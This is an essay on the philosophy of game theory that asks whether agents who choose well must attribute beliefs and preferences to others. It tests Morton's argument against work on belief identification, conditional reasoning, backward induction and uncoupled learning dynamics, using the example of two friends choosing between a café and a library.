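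The box example also reveals an ambiguity in Morton's premise that agents choose their best acts. The best act could be the one that best serves B's preferences given the facts. In that case, a B who wants the book should open the right-hand box, and agents who always chose well would never look in the wrong place. A could attribute beliefs to them, but the beliefs behind their choices would never mislead them, and she could predict their acts equally well from the facts and their preferences. The best act could instead be the best one given what B has learned, so that he can choose well and still find an empty box. But A would then need an oracle that takes account of each agent's information, and its answers would depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Morton does not have to choose between these readings in his examples, because the only beliefs he derives in them are true.

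### How confident B is

Degrees of belief are harder to recover. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives the example of a woman whose paralysed husband may recover. She cares more about money if he recovers, so her bets reflect both how likely she thinks his recovery is and how much the money would then matter to her. If she gives recovery a probability of 1/2 but would value money twice as much if he recovered, she will bet exactly like someone who gives recovery a probability of 2/3 and values money equally either way.

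The problem is general. Let μ(s) be a person's degree of belief in a state of the world s, and u(s) what an act is worth to her in that state. The expected payoff of the act is the sum of μ(s)u(s) over all states. If we replace μ with another belief ν that also gives every state a nonzero probability, and multiply u(s) by μ(s)/ν(s), each term in the sum stays the same. A complete record of her choices between acts would therefore fit both beliefs. Leonard Savage, a founder of the modern theory of subjective probability, admitted in a letter to Robert Aumann that the problem was serious but said he would live with it until something better came along.

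For B, the relevant state is where A will be. The rescaling multiplies his payoffs in each row by a positive number, so it does not change how he ranks the outcomes within a row. A learns only that ranking when she supposes that she has only one act. So although the variants corrected her mistake about his preferences, she cannot use them to learn how confident he is that she will come.

Economists usually avoid the problem by making an assumption. Kübler and Polemarchakis (2017), in *The Identification of Beliefs from Asset Demand*, derive conditions under which an investor's demand for assets, as prices and wealth vary, identifies both beliefs and attitudes to risk. According to Tsakas, ordinary choices can identify beliefs only if one assumes that the value of a payoff does not depend on the state. Others have proposed asking people what they would choose if they were told the probability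 of each state, which Tsakas considers cumbersome because it relies on hypothetical choices. A's oracle removes this difficulty because she can ask it about as many hypothetical choices as she likes. With the lottery from the quarrel, she can find the odds at which B's best act changes. If she then asks about the situation in which she chooses for herself, B's best act given his information shows whether his confidence is above or below those odds.

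Tsakas proposes a method that uses bets people could actually make. Suppose the husband is in a drug trial, with an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which he took, so her bets on the treatment are not distorted. Say her bets imply a probability of 3/5 that he took the drug if he recovered, and 1/3 if he did not. If r is her overall probability that he will recover, then 3r/5 + (1 − r)/3 must equal 1/2, the chance that he got the drug, so r is 5/8. Her probability that he would recover on the placebo is then (5/8 × 2/5) ÷ 1/2, or 1/2. A could do the same with B if she found something related to where she goes, such as which bus she caught, that he would not care about once he knew where she was.

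A theorem by Bergemann, Morris and Takahashi, in *Interdependent preferences and strategic distinguishability*, is the closest result to Morton's claim about all possible strategic situations. It concerns agents whose preferences depend on one another, because they have different information or for psychological reasons. Some finite game is guaranteed to make two such agents behave differently exactly when their hierarchies of interdependent preferences differ. So if two combinations of belief and utility gave an agent the same hierarchy, no game would be guaranteed to reveal which was right. This supports Morton's claim that best acts can reveal whatever is relevant to choosing them, but it also means that these acts need not divide it neatly into what the agent wants and what he believes.

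### Being able to attribute and needing to

Even if A can overcome all these difficulties, a twin with the same oracle who never asked about variants would make the same choices.

The published abstract of Morton's paper nevertheless describes its subject as the routines of attribution that agents "need to possess" to enter into cooperative arrangements. His best case for this need follows the reverse argument and concerns two neighbouring farmers. Tom can help Dave with his harvest now and hope that Dave will help him next month, but Dave is about to move to Hawaii and by then will have nothing to gain from helping. Morton says that even if Tom were convinced it would be rational for Dave to keep his promise, he would lie awake wondering whether Dave would keep it. Evidence that Dave can bind himself to a future act would reassure Tom, but he could not recognise such evidence without some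 concept of binding.

This gives Tom a good reason to think about Dave's mind, but only if Tom has no oracle. If he had one, he could ask it whether to help. Morton's farmers therefore show what people may need when they have to judge one another from evidence. His reverse argument shows what agents could work out if they didn't need to judge this way. Neither shows that every agent that chooses well must have concepts of preference and belief.

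The reverse argument does support a conditional claim about what an agent could work out. Suppose A has an oracle for both agents, can consider variants in which each of them has only one act, and can rely on B to choose his best act. If B's preferences stay the same across the variants, she can work out how he ranks any two outcomes that differ only in what he does. She could learn more about how strong his preferences are by using lotteries. To find out what he believes, she would also need to ask what he would do if he had seen something different. If preferences and beliefs are real as electrons are, as Dietrich and List argue in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (2012), she will have found only evidence of them.

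## What conditional and counterfactual thinking adds

A's oracle has to answer questions about situations she is not in, because she can learn almost nothing about B from its answer about her actual situation. In Domcord I, B might prefer either column in each row of the matrix, so there are four possible patterns of preference. The answer "library" fits all four, since for all A knows, the library is best for her wherever B goes. She can rule out the three incorrect patterns only by asking about variants in which she or B has a single available act.

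A could answer some of these questions from experience. If the café closed for a week, she would find out what is best for her when B can't go there. But she would have to wait for such events, and some of the situations she needs may never occur. Morton therefore assumes that his agents can think conditionally. His example of such thinking concerns what will happen if something else happens, whereas A's question to the oracle begins "suppose that I was in a situation like this except that". These are different kinds of conditional, and A can go wrong by confusing them.

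### Three kinds of "if"

A material conditional is true whenever its first part is false or its second part is true. In Domcord I, B will not go to the café, so the material conditional "if B goes to the café, A's best act is to join him there" is true. So is "if B goes to the café, A's best act is to go to the library." An oracle that answered in material conditionals would never be wrong, but A could learn nothing by asking it about events that will not happen.

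With an indicative conditional, one supposes that something is actually true and works out what else must be true. For example, if A hears a rumour that B is at the café, she might think, "If B chose the café, he has already returned his book." She treats his choice as evidence and changes her view of him to fit it.

In a counterfactual conditional, one supposes that something is different from how it actually is and keeps as much else the same as possible. A might think, "If B were to choose the café, he would worry about the fine all afternoon," imagining that B still has the book. Both thoughts are reasonable, even though B is happy at the café in the first and miserable there in the second.

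A's variants have to be counterfactual. Suppose she treated it as new information that B could go only to the café. She might conclude that the library had closed early and that nobody would have to pay a fine today. The oracle's answer would then be about a B with no reason to worry, so she could not use it to work out what the actual B prefers.

### Choosing against a near-copy

To call an act best is to compare its result with the results of acts the agent does not perform, so the notion of a best act already involves conditionals. In Domcord I it makes no difference whether A reads them as indicative or counterfactual. It does in a Prisoner's Dilemma with these payoffs:

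| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose B is a near-copy of A. They choose in separate rooms and cannot influence each other, but they think so similarly that, whichever act A chooses, B chooses the same one with probability 0.9.

On the evidential view, A should choose the act that she would most like to learn she had chosen. She works out what to expect if she cooperates and what to expect if she defects, treating her own act as evidence about B's:

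- If she cooperates, she can expect 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7.
- If she defects, she can expect 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4.

She should therefore cooperate, and the same is true whenever the probability of a match is above 5/7.

On the causal view, A should ask what each act would bring about. Her choice has no effect on B's, so she should use the same probability that he cooperates, c, for both of her acts. Cooperating is worth 3c, and defecting is worth 5c + (1 − c), or 1 + 4c. Defecting is the dominant act, and it is better by 1 + c whatever c is.

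Evidentialists can point out that if many such pairs played, the cooperators would get almost twice as much as the defectors. They can ask what use a theory of good choice is if its followers predictably do worse. Causalists reply that the comparison is unfair, because the cooperators mostly had partners who cooperated and the defectors mostly did not. Each cooperator would have got more by defecting against the partner she had. A friend of A's who could see into B's room would tell her to defect whatever he saw there, and A knows this before she chooses.

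Causalists may also doubt that A's act is still evidence about B once she has thought about her situation. If the players tend to choose alike because they have similar inclinations, and A already knows her own, she may learn nothing more about B from her final choice. Evidential reasoning would then also favour defecting. But if we stipulate that the match remains at 0.9 given everything A knows about herself, the two views do conflict.

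The usual game matrix does not represent this correlation. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* notes that game theorists generally draw the matrix without assigning degrees of belief to the other player's acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theorem that a dominated act is never a best response holds only if each player believes that the others' choices do not depend on her own.

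Causalists can recommend cooperating if B might find out what A is going to do. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2013) considers players who each have beliefs about what the others would do if that player switched to another act. Suppose B intends to cooperate but, if A decided to defect, would notice with probability e and then defect too. Defecting would be worth 5(1 − e) + e, or 5 − 4e, to A. Cooperating would be worth 3, so A would do better to cooperate if e is above one half. A's act would affect B's in this case, whereas the near-copy's choice would be the same whatever A did.

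An oracle that names A's best act must therefore use one reading of the conditionals or the other. If the best act is the one that does best given what the others do, their acts stay fixed and A should defect. An evidentialist would reject that definition and build a different oracle, and Morton's method would not work with it. This oracle would tell A to cooperate in the actual situation. But it would tell her to defect if B could only cooperate, because she would get 5 instead of 3, and to defect if he could only defect, because she would get 1 instead of 0. If B has only one act, he cannot match her choice nine times out of ten, so removing an act also removes the correlation. Morton assumes that an act which is best against each of B's acts is best overall. That inference fails with the evidential oracle, whose answer about the actual situation depends on how alike the players are as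 well as on what they prefer.

### How B would take an unexpected move

In the games so far, the players choose at the same time. If A moves first and B can see what she does, he may change his mind about her, and her best act can depend on how he changes it.

Suppose A can stay at home, which gives both friends 2, or go out. If she goes out, B learns that she has, and each of them then chooses between the café and the library without knowing the other's choice. A now prefers to meet at the café and B at the library:

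| After A goes out | B: café | B: library |
|---|---|---|
| **A: café** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A: library** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

B might reason that A gave up a guaranteed 2 by going out. She can get at most 1 at the library, so she must be on her way to the café, and he should go there too. If A expects him to think this, she should go out and get 3. But B might instead have been sure she would stay at home, and conclude she went out by mistake or on a whim. He might then go to the library, expecting to find her there. If A expects this, she should stay at home.

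Let q be B's degree of belief, if A went out, that she was going to the café. The café would be worth q to him and the library 3(1 − q), so he would choose the café if q were above 3/4. A should go out if she thinks the probability that he would choose the café is above 2/3. Both friends' preferences are the same whether or not she should go out. Her best choice depends on what B would come to believe if she went out, and he never forms that belief if she stays at home.

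To work out what would be best for B if she went out, A has to suppose that she chooses to go out while all her other acts remain available, and then ask what would be best for B given what he has learned from her choice. She cannot work this out by removing her other acts, because if she had to go out, B could infer nothing from her doing so. Her going out is informative only because she could have stayed at home.

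To know that staying at home is best, A must consider what would happen if she went out, even though she will not. Selten and Leopold studied such conditionals in *Subjunctive Conditionals in Decision and Game Theory* (1982). Selten had earlier proposed treating an unexpected move as a slip, as when a trembling hand presses the wrong button. If B takes A's going out as a slip, he learns nothing from it about where she will go next. Stalnaker's *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* (1996) gives beliefs a larger role, since an agent deciding what to do has to consider what others might believe about the effects of her choices and how their possible acts might change her own beliefs.

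*An abstract approach to reasoning about games with mistaken and changing beliefs* (Löwe and Pacuit, 2008) illustrates such a change of belief with a soap opera. Walter is having an affair with Mary, the best friend of his wife, Sue. He believes that Mary will never make him choose between them, since she would lose Sue's friendship if Sue found out. Then Mary tells him to choose. Walter could conclude that she does not care about Sue. Instead he keeps his view of what Mary wants and changes his view of what she believes: she must expect him to choose her. He is right about this, but he still thinks that Sue would never forgive Mary, and that Mary knows this and would not dare to tell her. So he refuses, and Mary tells Sue.

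Löwe and Pacuit represent each character's beliefs about the others' preferences, and beliefs about those beliefs, at every point in the story. Each character works backwards from the possible endings using whatever he or she believes at the time. The model has no rule for how Walter should revise his beliefs when Mary surprises him, so anyone who uses it has to supply one.

### Rationality at points the players never reach

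Perhaps rationality itself determines how B should revise his beliefs, at least in games of perfect information, where players move one at a time and see every earlier move. One such game has three moves. A can stop, which gives each player 2, or pass. If she passes, B can stop, which gives each player 1, or pass back to her. A can then stop, which gives each player 0, or finish, which gives each player 3.

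The usual way to solve such a game is backward induction, which starts at the last move. There, A would finish, because 3 is more than 0. B would therefore pass, because 3 is more than 1, and so A should pass at the start. Each gets 3.

At a 1998 conference, a round table of game theorists and philosophers discussed whether rational players must play like this. Halpern, in *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* (2001), tried to explain what happened there. Robert Aumann presented a theorem that players in such games must follow backward induction if they have common knowledge that they are all substantively rational. Stalnaker then presented a theorem, in the same terms, that they need not, and both proofs were correct. Players have common knowledge of something if they all know it, all know that they all know it, and so on. A player is substantively rational if, for every point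 in the game, she would choose rationally there if she reached it.

They differ over what "if she were to reach it" means. Suppose A stops at her first move. She would finish if she got to her last move, but B would stop if he got a turn, and all of this is common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out an example of this form, which Halpern devised to illustrate Stalnaker's result. A is rational to stop, because passing would get her 1 instead of 2, and she would also be rational to finish, so the disagreement is about whether B would be rational to stop.

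On Stalnaker's reading, we have to ask what B would believe if he got a turn. A would have done something he knew she would not do, so he might no longer be sure that she would finish. If he thought she might stop at the end and leave them with nothing, he could reasonably settle for 1. The players are then rational at every point, this is common knowledge, and they still get only 2 each.

Aumann judges B's plan by what B knows in the actual situation, where B's turn never comes. B knows that A would finish if she had the chance, so a plan to stop and take 1 when passing would lead to 3 is irrational by that standard. This is therefore not a case of common knowledge of rationality. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) states Aumann's 1995 theorem formally. Each player knows his own strategy and knows that the actual state is in a certain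 set, but not which state it is. This description stays the same when a player imagines a move that no one will make.

Halpern proves both theorems in one model by adding a function that takes a state and a point in the game and returns the state that would obtain if the players reached that point. He imposes three conditions on it:

- The players do reach the point in the new state.
- If they were going to reach it anyway, nothing changes.
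- Their strategies for the rest of the game stay the same.

Stalnaker's result holds under these conditions. To get Aumann's result, Halpern adds a fourth condition, that no player starts to consider possible a continuation by the others that he had ruled out. B violates it in the example, because he had ruled out A's stopping at the end and now considers it possible. Samet (1993), in *Hypothetical Knowledge and Games with Perfect Information*, had represented such reasoning differently, by changing what a player knows when he adopts a hypothesis. Halpern has shown that functions like his can capture this reasoning too.

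Some critics think that common knowledge of rationality is incoherent at points the players never reach. Their standard example is the centipede game, in which A and B take turns choosing whether to stop or pass. Suppose the payoffs, with A's first, are 2, 1 if A stops at once; 1, 4 if B stops next; 4, 3 if A stops after that; and 3, 6 if she passes again. By backward induction, A would stop at her last move, so B would stop before it, so A should stop at the start. To work this out, she must know that B is rational and that he knows she is. Cristina Bicchieri and Philip Reny pointed out that if B also knows everything A knows, he can work out that she will stop at the start. If he gets a turn anyway, he can no longer know everything that led him to this conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Reny argued that common knowledge of rationality is possible only in trivial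 games, where players following backward induction reach every point.

Aumann's theorem was a reply to this objection. His players consider what they would do at points they know they will not reach, and never have to explain how they got there. He called these conditionals "substantive" and said they were neither material nor counterfactual. Later writers have interpreted them as describing what players know before the game begins, or as concerning only rationality from a given point onwards. On the second interpretation, B treats his turn as the start of a new game. He may think A has just made a mistake, as long as he is sure that everyone will be rational from now on. Common knowledge of future rationality is enough for backward induction.

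This policy is reasonable for B after one surprising move, but less so if A keeps surprising him. Other rules for revising beliefs can also lead players back to backward induction, but every such rule, including this one, assumes more than that the players are rational and know it.

Bonanno's material rationality is a weaker requirement, under which players need to choose rationally only at the points they actually reach. In the three-move game above, A can then stop at once because she expects B to stop, whatever his reasons would have been. *Subjunctive conditionals and revealed preference* (1998) argues that subjunctive conditionals about unreached points are meaningless in the classical model of games, so backward induction, though valid there, does not use them.

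Common knowledge of rationality therefore leads to backward induction if the players would keep their expectations about the rest of the game after an unexpected move, but otherwise it need not. Stalnaker's reading is more useful for A, because she is deciding whether to make such a move, and B's response will depend on what he believes after it. In the three-move game, the friends have the same preferences and both know it, yet A should pass if B would still trust her to finish, and otherwise stop. She could not work out which to do by learning more about what he wants.

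Suppose A asks the oracle what B should do if she passed, given what he would then believe, and it answers that he should stop. For B, passing would be worth three times his confidence that A would finish, and stopping would be worth 1, so his confidence would have to be at most 1/3. A can therefore infer something about a belief that B does not have, and will never have if she stops. But she already knew that he would stop, which was all she needed to know to choose.

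## Whether it is enough to forecast or learn what others do

A could ignore B's mind and go by his habits. Suppose she has noted where he went on 40 afternoons, and he was at the library on 34. If her degree of belief follows this record, p is 0.85. In Domcord I she should go to the library if p is above one half, so she goes there and expects a payoff of 1.7, against 0.3 at the café. She has used her own payoffs and a forecast of B's act, without considering what he wants or believes.

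This suggests a rival to Morton's account, in which an agent needs probabilities for what others will do, and a concept of their minds is at most one way to get them.

### Where the forecast comes from

In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Kadane and Larkey (1982) treated probabilities in games as degrees of belief. According to *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* (1998), they held that a player should maximise her expected utility given her probabilities for the others' moves, and that no standard of rationality governs how she arrives at those probabilities. On this view, it is an empirical question for her whether the other players are rational or think that she is.

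Several traditional distinctions then lose their importance. Kadane and Larkey mention the distinction between two-player and many-player games, and the one between games where one player's gain is another's loss and games where it need not be. If A needs only probabilities for whatever the others might do, adding a third friend makes her table bigger but doesn't change her method. Kadane and Larkey thought the difference between playing once and playing repeatedly became more important. This makes sense, because earlier rounds give A evidence about B, and what she does today may change what he does tomorrow.

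Harsanyi (1982), in his comments on *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, replied that this throws away information. Game theory's solution concepts describe rational action when all players expect each other to be rational, and if A knows she is in such a game, she should use that fact. He added that even when players do not expect complete rationality, the theory can help them form reasonable expectations.

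Suppose B was at the café on thirty of the forty afternoons, but today he has a book due. Going by the raw count, A would expect him at the café, though his preferences make the library more likely. Harsanyi's advice is clearly better here than relying on the raw count. But Kadane and Larkey also let A take the book into account. She might raise p because she knows B wants to avoid a fine, or she might look only at earlier afternoons when he had a book due. With enough of those, she could reach the same forecast without any view about what he wants.

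Harsanyi's information is also more useful in some games than in others. In Domcord I, B's payoffs and rationality determine where he will go. If both friends want only to meet and like both places equally, B's payoffs and rationality don't determine his choice, and A may have only the record to predict it from.

*Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* describes Harsanyi's method for games in which players are uncertain of one another's preferences. The players' beliefs about one another must fit a common prior, as if each player had been drawn at random from a population whose make-up everyone knows. If B is drawn from a population in which seven in ten people have a book due and will therefore go to the library, then p is at least 0.7 whatever the other three in ten do, and A should go there too. A still bases her forecast on what different people would want, whereas Kadane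 and Larkey would let her form it in any way she likes.

Morton objects to starting from probabilities of what others will do, because strategic reasoning is meant to produce them. His objection holds for an agent who knows only the payoffs. An agent with a record of what others have done can start from such probabilities, and her decision then becomes an ordinary choice under uncertainty, as Morton's opponents want.

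An example in Brandenburger and Aumann helps to answer the worry that A could look up her own choice in B's forecast of her if she knew it. A woman buying a car knows the salesman's statistics on how customers bargain, so she knows his probabilities for her own behaviour. These describe what customers like her tend to do, and she still has to decide how much to offer.

John Nash described a way for players to reach an equilibrium without reasoning about minds or making forecasts. In his 1950 thesis, which *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* quotes, large populations supply the participants for each position in a game. The participants only gather evidence about how well each of their own acts tends to do. They don't need to know the whole game or be able to reason in complex ways.

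### Knowing what others do and guessing it

Rational players who know what the others will do are in equilibrium even if they know nothing about one another's payoffs. When two players have only conjectures about what the other will do, Brandenburger and Aumann assume that both know the payoffs and each other's rationality and conjectures. Here, knowing something means giving it probability 1.

The proof uses the agents' knowledge of each other's payoffs. In the quarrel, B wants to avoid A and gets 3 from having the café to himself and 1 from having the library to himself. If B thinks A might go to either place, and he knows that she is rational and knows her payoffs and her conjecture about him, then both of her acts must in fact be best responses to that conjecture. That is possible only if she gives each of his acts a probability of 1/2. She can reason about him in the same way, so his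 probability that she will go to the café must be 3/4, and these are the equilibrium probabilities.

Suppose B thinks A will go to the café with probability 1/2. A knows this, but wrongly thinks that B likes the two places equally. So she thinks he is indifferent, and gives each of his acts a probability of 1/2. That leaves her indifferent, so his conjecture is reasonable too. Each friend is rational, is certain that the other is, and knows the other's conjecture. But the conjectures are not an equilibrium, because B expects 1.5 from the café and 0.5 from the library, and so will go to the café. A thinks she has an even chance of finding him at either place, although she would be certain to find him at the café.

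Brandenburger and Aumann note that knowing one's own payoffs is not enough for their theorem. This example suggests that not knowing B's preferences makes A's forecast worse but doesn't stop her from choosing the best response to it. Watching where he goes for a few afternoons might correct the forecast. With three or more players, the theorem also requires that they have a common prior and that their conjectures be common knowledge.

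### Learning to predict

A record of B's past behaviour is a good guide for A only if he keeps behaving as he did while she compiled it, and he may not if he is also learning from her behaviour. Suppose the friends want only to meet, like both places equally, and each go wherever the other went last time. If A starts at the café and B at the library, they swap places every afternoon and never meet. Each is at the café exactly half the time, so a forecast of 1/2 based on the long-run record is accurate but doesn't help either of them decide where to go.

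A cleverer learner would notice the alternation. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993), Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer considered players who can notice any pattern they thought possible from the start. The same players keep meeting forever. Each knows her own payoffs but need not know anyone else's. She starts with probabilities for the policies the others might be following, and updates them by Bayes' rule. A policy gives an act for every possible history of play. She always follows one that maximises her expected payoff over the future, with later payoffs counting for less.

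For example, A might think it equally likely that B goes to the library every day, goes every other day, or tosses a coin each day to decide. In fact B goes every day. After seeing him there two days in a row, A can rule out the second possibility. After five days in a row, A gives the coin a probability of only 1/33, because coin tosses would produce that run with probability 1/32. A then expects B to be there tomorrow with probability 65/66.

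Kalai and Lehrer proved that if no player gives probability zero to anything the actual policies make possible, the players eventually predict the future of the game almost perfectly, and their play comes close to that of a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. For A, it is enough to give some positive probability, however small, to the policy B is really following. She learns how the game will actually go, but she may remain wrong about what B would do if she went somewhere she never goes. She might therefore predict every afternoon correctly and still be unable to answer questions about variants.

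The condition is hard for both players to meet, even though it looks mild. Suppose two people repeatedly play matching pennies, where one wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ, and each cares only about winning the current round. Each has a list of definite policies that the other might be following, and gives every policy on it a positive probability. If each player's actual policy were on the other's list, both would eventually be almost certain of the other's next move and would choose the move that beats it. But only one player can win each round, so at least one must be following a policy that the other had ruled out from the start.

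John Nachbar showed in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1997) that this conflict between predicting well and choosing well arises in many repeated games. If players are open-minded enough to learn any policy in a suitably broad range, their own best policies given their beliefs tend to fall outside that range. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem still holds, but open-minded players will not necessarily satisfy its condition. Their initial beliefs must also be compatible, and the theorem does not explain how they would come to be.

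### Learning from regret

A player can also learn without predicting anyone. She only has to check whether she would have done better by choosing differently.

In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) call a learning process uncoupled if a player's adjustments may depend on her own payoffs and on what the other players do, but not on the other players' payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell remark that it is much easier to observe what other players do than why they do it.

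In 2000 they had introduced an uncoupled rule called regret matching. Suppose A's last act was j. For every other act k, she works out how much more she would have got, on average, if she had chosen k every time she chose j:

D(j, k) = (1/t) × the sum, over the past rounds in which she chose j, of u(k, b) − u(j, b)

Here t is the number of rounds so far, b is what B did in a given round, and u gives A's payoffs. A's regret for not having chosen k is D(j, k) if that is positive, and zero otherwise. She switches to k with a probability equal to this regret divided by a fixed number, which is large enough that she always has some chance of repeating her last act.

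Suppose the friends who keep changing places each value meeting at 1 and missing each other at 0. After ten afternoons, A has been at the café five times, and each time B was at the library. If she had gone to the library on those five days, she would have got 5 instead of 0, so her regret is 5/10. If she was at the café on the tenth afternoon and the fixed number is 4, tomorrow she will go to the library with probability 1/8, which is her regret divided by 4, and to the café with probability 7/8. B has the same regret about his own last act, so if he follows the same rule he will also switch with probability 1/8. They meet if exactly one of them switches, which has a probability of 2 × 1/8 × 7/8, or about 22 per cent. The forecast of 1/2 did not reflect the pattern that kept them apart, but A's regret does, because it is calculated from each of her acts together with what B did at the time.

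Hart and Mas-Colell proved that if every player follows this rule, the frequencies of the combinations of acts over the whole history converge, with probability 1, to the set of correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann had introduced earlier, the players' choices may depend on related signals. Suppose A would rather meet at the café and B at the library. A meeting is worth 3 to the friend who prefers the place and 1 to the other, and missing each other is worth 0. They could go to the café when it rains and to the library when it doesn't. On a wet day A knows that B will be at the café, so she should go there. He should go there too, although he prefers the library. If it rains half the time, each gets 2 on average. In the Nash equilibrium where both choose randomly and independently, each gets 3/4 on average.

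More exactly, let π(j, b) be the probability that A's signal leads her to choose j and B's leads him to choose b. These probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if, for any acts j and k of A's, the sum over b of π(j, b) × [u(k, b) − u(j, b)] is at most zero, and likewise for B. This means that A never gains, on average, by choosing k when her signal suggests j. If we replace π with the frequencies of past play, the sum is D(j, k). So once nobody has any regret, those frequencies form a correlated equilibrium. The hard part of the proof is showing that the regrets shrink to zero. The friends can use their shared history to coordinate, so they don't need the weather.

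The correlated equilibria include every Nash equilibrium, along with many that are not Nash equilibria. The theorem is also about averages, so the friends may keep changing what they do, and the frequencies may move around within the set instead of settling on one point. In Domcord I this makes little difference, because the only correlated equilibrium is for both friends to be at the library. Regret matching would take A there on almost all afternoons, even though the only payoffs she looked at were her own.

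### Why simple adjustment can miss an equilibrium

Hart and Mas-Colell's 2003 theorem concerns whether players can learn to reach a Nash equilibrium in every game of a family if their learning is uncoupled, meaning that no player's adjustments depend on the others' payoffs. Every game in the family has exactly one equilibrium, which ought to make learning easier. Each player continuously adjusts a mixed strategy, the probabilities with which she chooses her acts. Her adjustment depends only on everyone's current strategies and her own payoffs, so the process has no memory or randomness. The adjustment must also vary smoothly with the strategies, and small departures from the equilibrium must die away at a steady rate. The theorem shows that, for some families, no such process always converges to the equilibrium, even if the family contains only certain games and others with nearly the same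 payoffs.

One of their examples, originally from James Jordan, has three players. In terms of the story, A wants to avoid B, B wants to avoid C, and C wants to avoid A. A gets a payoff close to 1 from being at the café while B is at the library, and exactly 1 from being at the library while B is at the café. B's and C's payoffs follow the same pattern. If all these payoffs are exactly 1, each friend goes to the café with probability 1/2 in equilibrium.

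In such games a friend's equilibrium probability depends on somebody else's payoffs. A's probability has to make C indifferent between the two places, so it is determined by how much C likes the café. Suppose A's current probability is 0.52, and B's and C's are 1/2. If C slightly preferred being at the café without A to being at the library without her, these probabilities would be the equilibrium, and A would have to stay at 0.52. But her rule does not depend on C's payoffs, so she also has to stay at 0.52 if C likes both places equally, even though she should then return to 1/2.

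The same holds for each friend, so nobody corrects a small departure of her own when the other two are at 1/2. The friends can correct one another's departures only indirectly, which is not enough. Three numbers, called the eigenvalues of the process, determine whether small departures from the equilibrium grow or shrink. Every small departure dies away only if all three eigenvalues have negative real parts. But the eigenvalues add up to the total rate at which the friends respond to their own departures, which is zero, so they cannot all have negative real parts.

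Earlier results of this kind assumed that players move towards acts with higher payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell do not assume this, so their negative result also covers uncoupled rules that look strange or self-defeating. A rule that can use everyone's payoffs can easily succeed in these games by moving each player straight towards the equilibrium.

They also point out that converging to an equilibrium is more demanding than being in one. A player in an uncoupled process knows enough to recognise that her strategy is a best response, but this knowledge doesn't guarantee that she and the others will reach an equilibrium if they start outside one.

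The theorem does not apply to some families of games. Uncoupled processes can always reach equilibrium in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss, and in games that players can solve by iterated dominance, such as Domcord I. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that a game's membership in the first family is itself information about the other player, because A can work out B's payoffs from her own.

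### Finding an equilibrium by chance

The theorem does not cover players who remember earlier rounds and experiment at random. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, show that remembering two rounds is enough for such players to reach an equilibrium in definite acts, with probability 1, in any game that has one. Under their rule, a player repeats their last act if every player acted the same way in both of the last two rounds and the player's own act was a best response to the others' acts. Otherwise, the player chooses at random.

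Once the players have been in an equilibrium for two rounds, each sees that her act was a best response, and they all stay there. Until then, they always have some chance of playing an equilibrium twice in a row, so they eventually will. The two friends who like both places equally would take ten afternoons on average to meet in the same place twice in a row, and neither needs to know that the other wants to meet.

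A player can even learn to play close to an equilibrium without knowing she has an opponent. In regret testing, a procedure from a 2006 paper by Dean Foster and Peyton Young, she keeps to one mixed strategy for a long time, occasionally trying other acts. If one of them did noticeably better on average, she picks a new strategy at random, and otherwise she mostly keeps the old one. She needs only a record of her own acts and payoffs, yet if everybody does this, play can be close to an equilibrium most of the time. Babichenko's *Completely uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibria* (2012) shows that, with finite memory, such procedures can lead to approximate equilibria, but no single one leads to exact equilibria in definite acts in almost all the games that have them.

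Random search is slow. Suppose ten players have two acts each and there is one equilibrium in which every player takes a definite act. Players choosing at random have a 1 in 1,024 chance of hitting it in any round, so they will need about a million rounds on average to hit it twice in a row.

Better procedures cannot, in general, avoid the need for many rounds. In *How Long to Equilibrium?* (2010), Sergiu Hart and Yishay Mansour proved that if each player starts out knowing only her own payoffs, the information players must exchange to reach a Nash equilibrium grows exponentially with the number of players in the worst case. Players exchange this information through their acts, so the number of rounds must grow exponentially too. The information needed to reach a correlated equilibrium grows only polynomially. With thirty players who have two acts each, one player's payoff table has more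 than a billion entries, and an equilibrium can depend on entries that only she knows. The bound is no obstacle in small games like those of the two friends.

### Later limits

The 2003 theorem depends on players keeping no extra internal variables, such as a forecast or a summary of past payoffs, as well as on their ignorance of the others' payoffs. Shamma and a colleague showed that, with such variables, some uncoupled process converges to the equilibrium of Jordan's game when play starts near it. Toonsi and Shamma (2025), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, extend this result to any finite game that has an isolated equilibrium in which every player gives every act a positive probability, and that meets a regularity condition almost all games satisfy.

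However, no single process learns the equilibrium of every game. Toonsi and Shamma construct pairs of games such that any process that learns the equilibrium of one fails to learn the equilibrium of the other. Whoever designs a process for A therefore has to know something about the game she is in. A may be able to do without information about other people's payoffs only because whoever chose her process had it.

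*Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) makes a similar distinction for players who gradually move towards a smoothed best response, which gives better acts higher probabilities but never makes any act certain. If an equilibrium lies in a region that meets a condition called uniform stability, players who start nearby and adjust slowly enough will approach it, however they smooth their responses. If the equilibrium itself is not uniformly stable, some ways of smoothing make the process unstable around it whenever the smoothing is slight.

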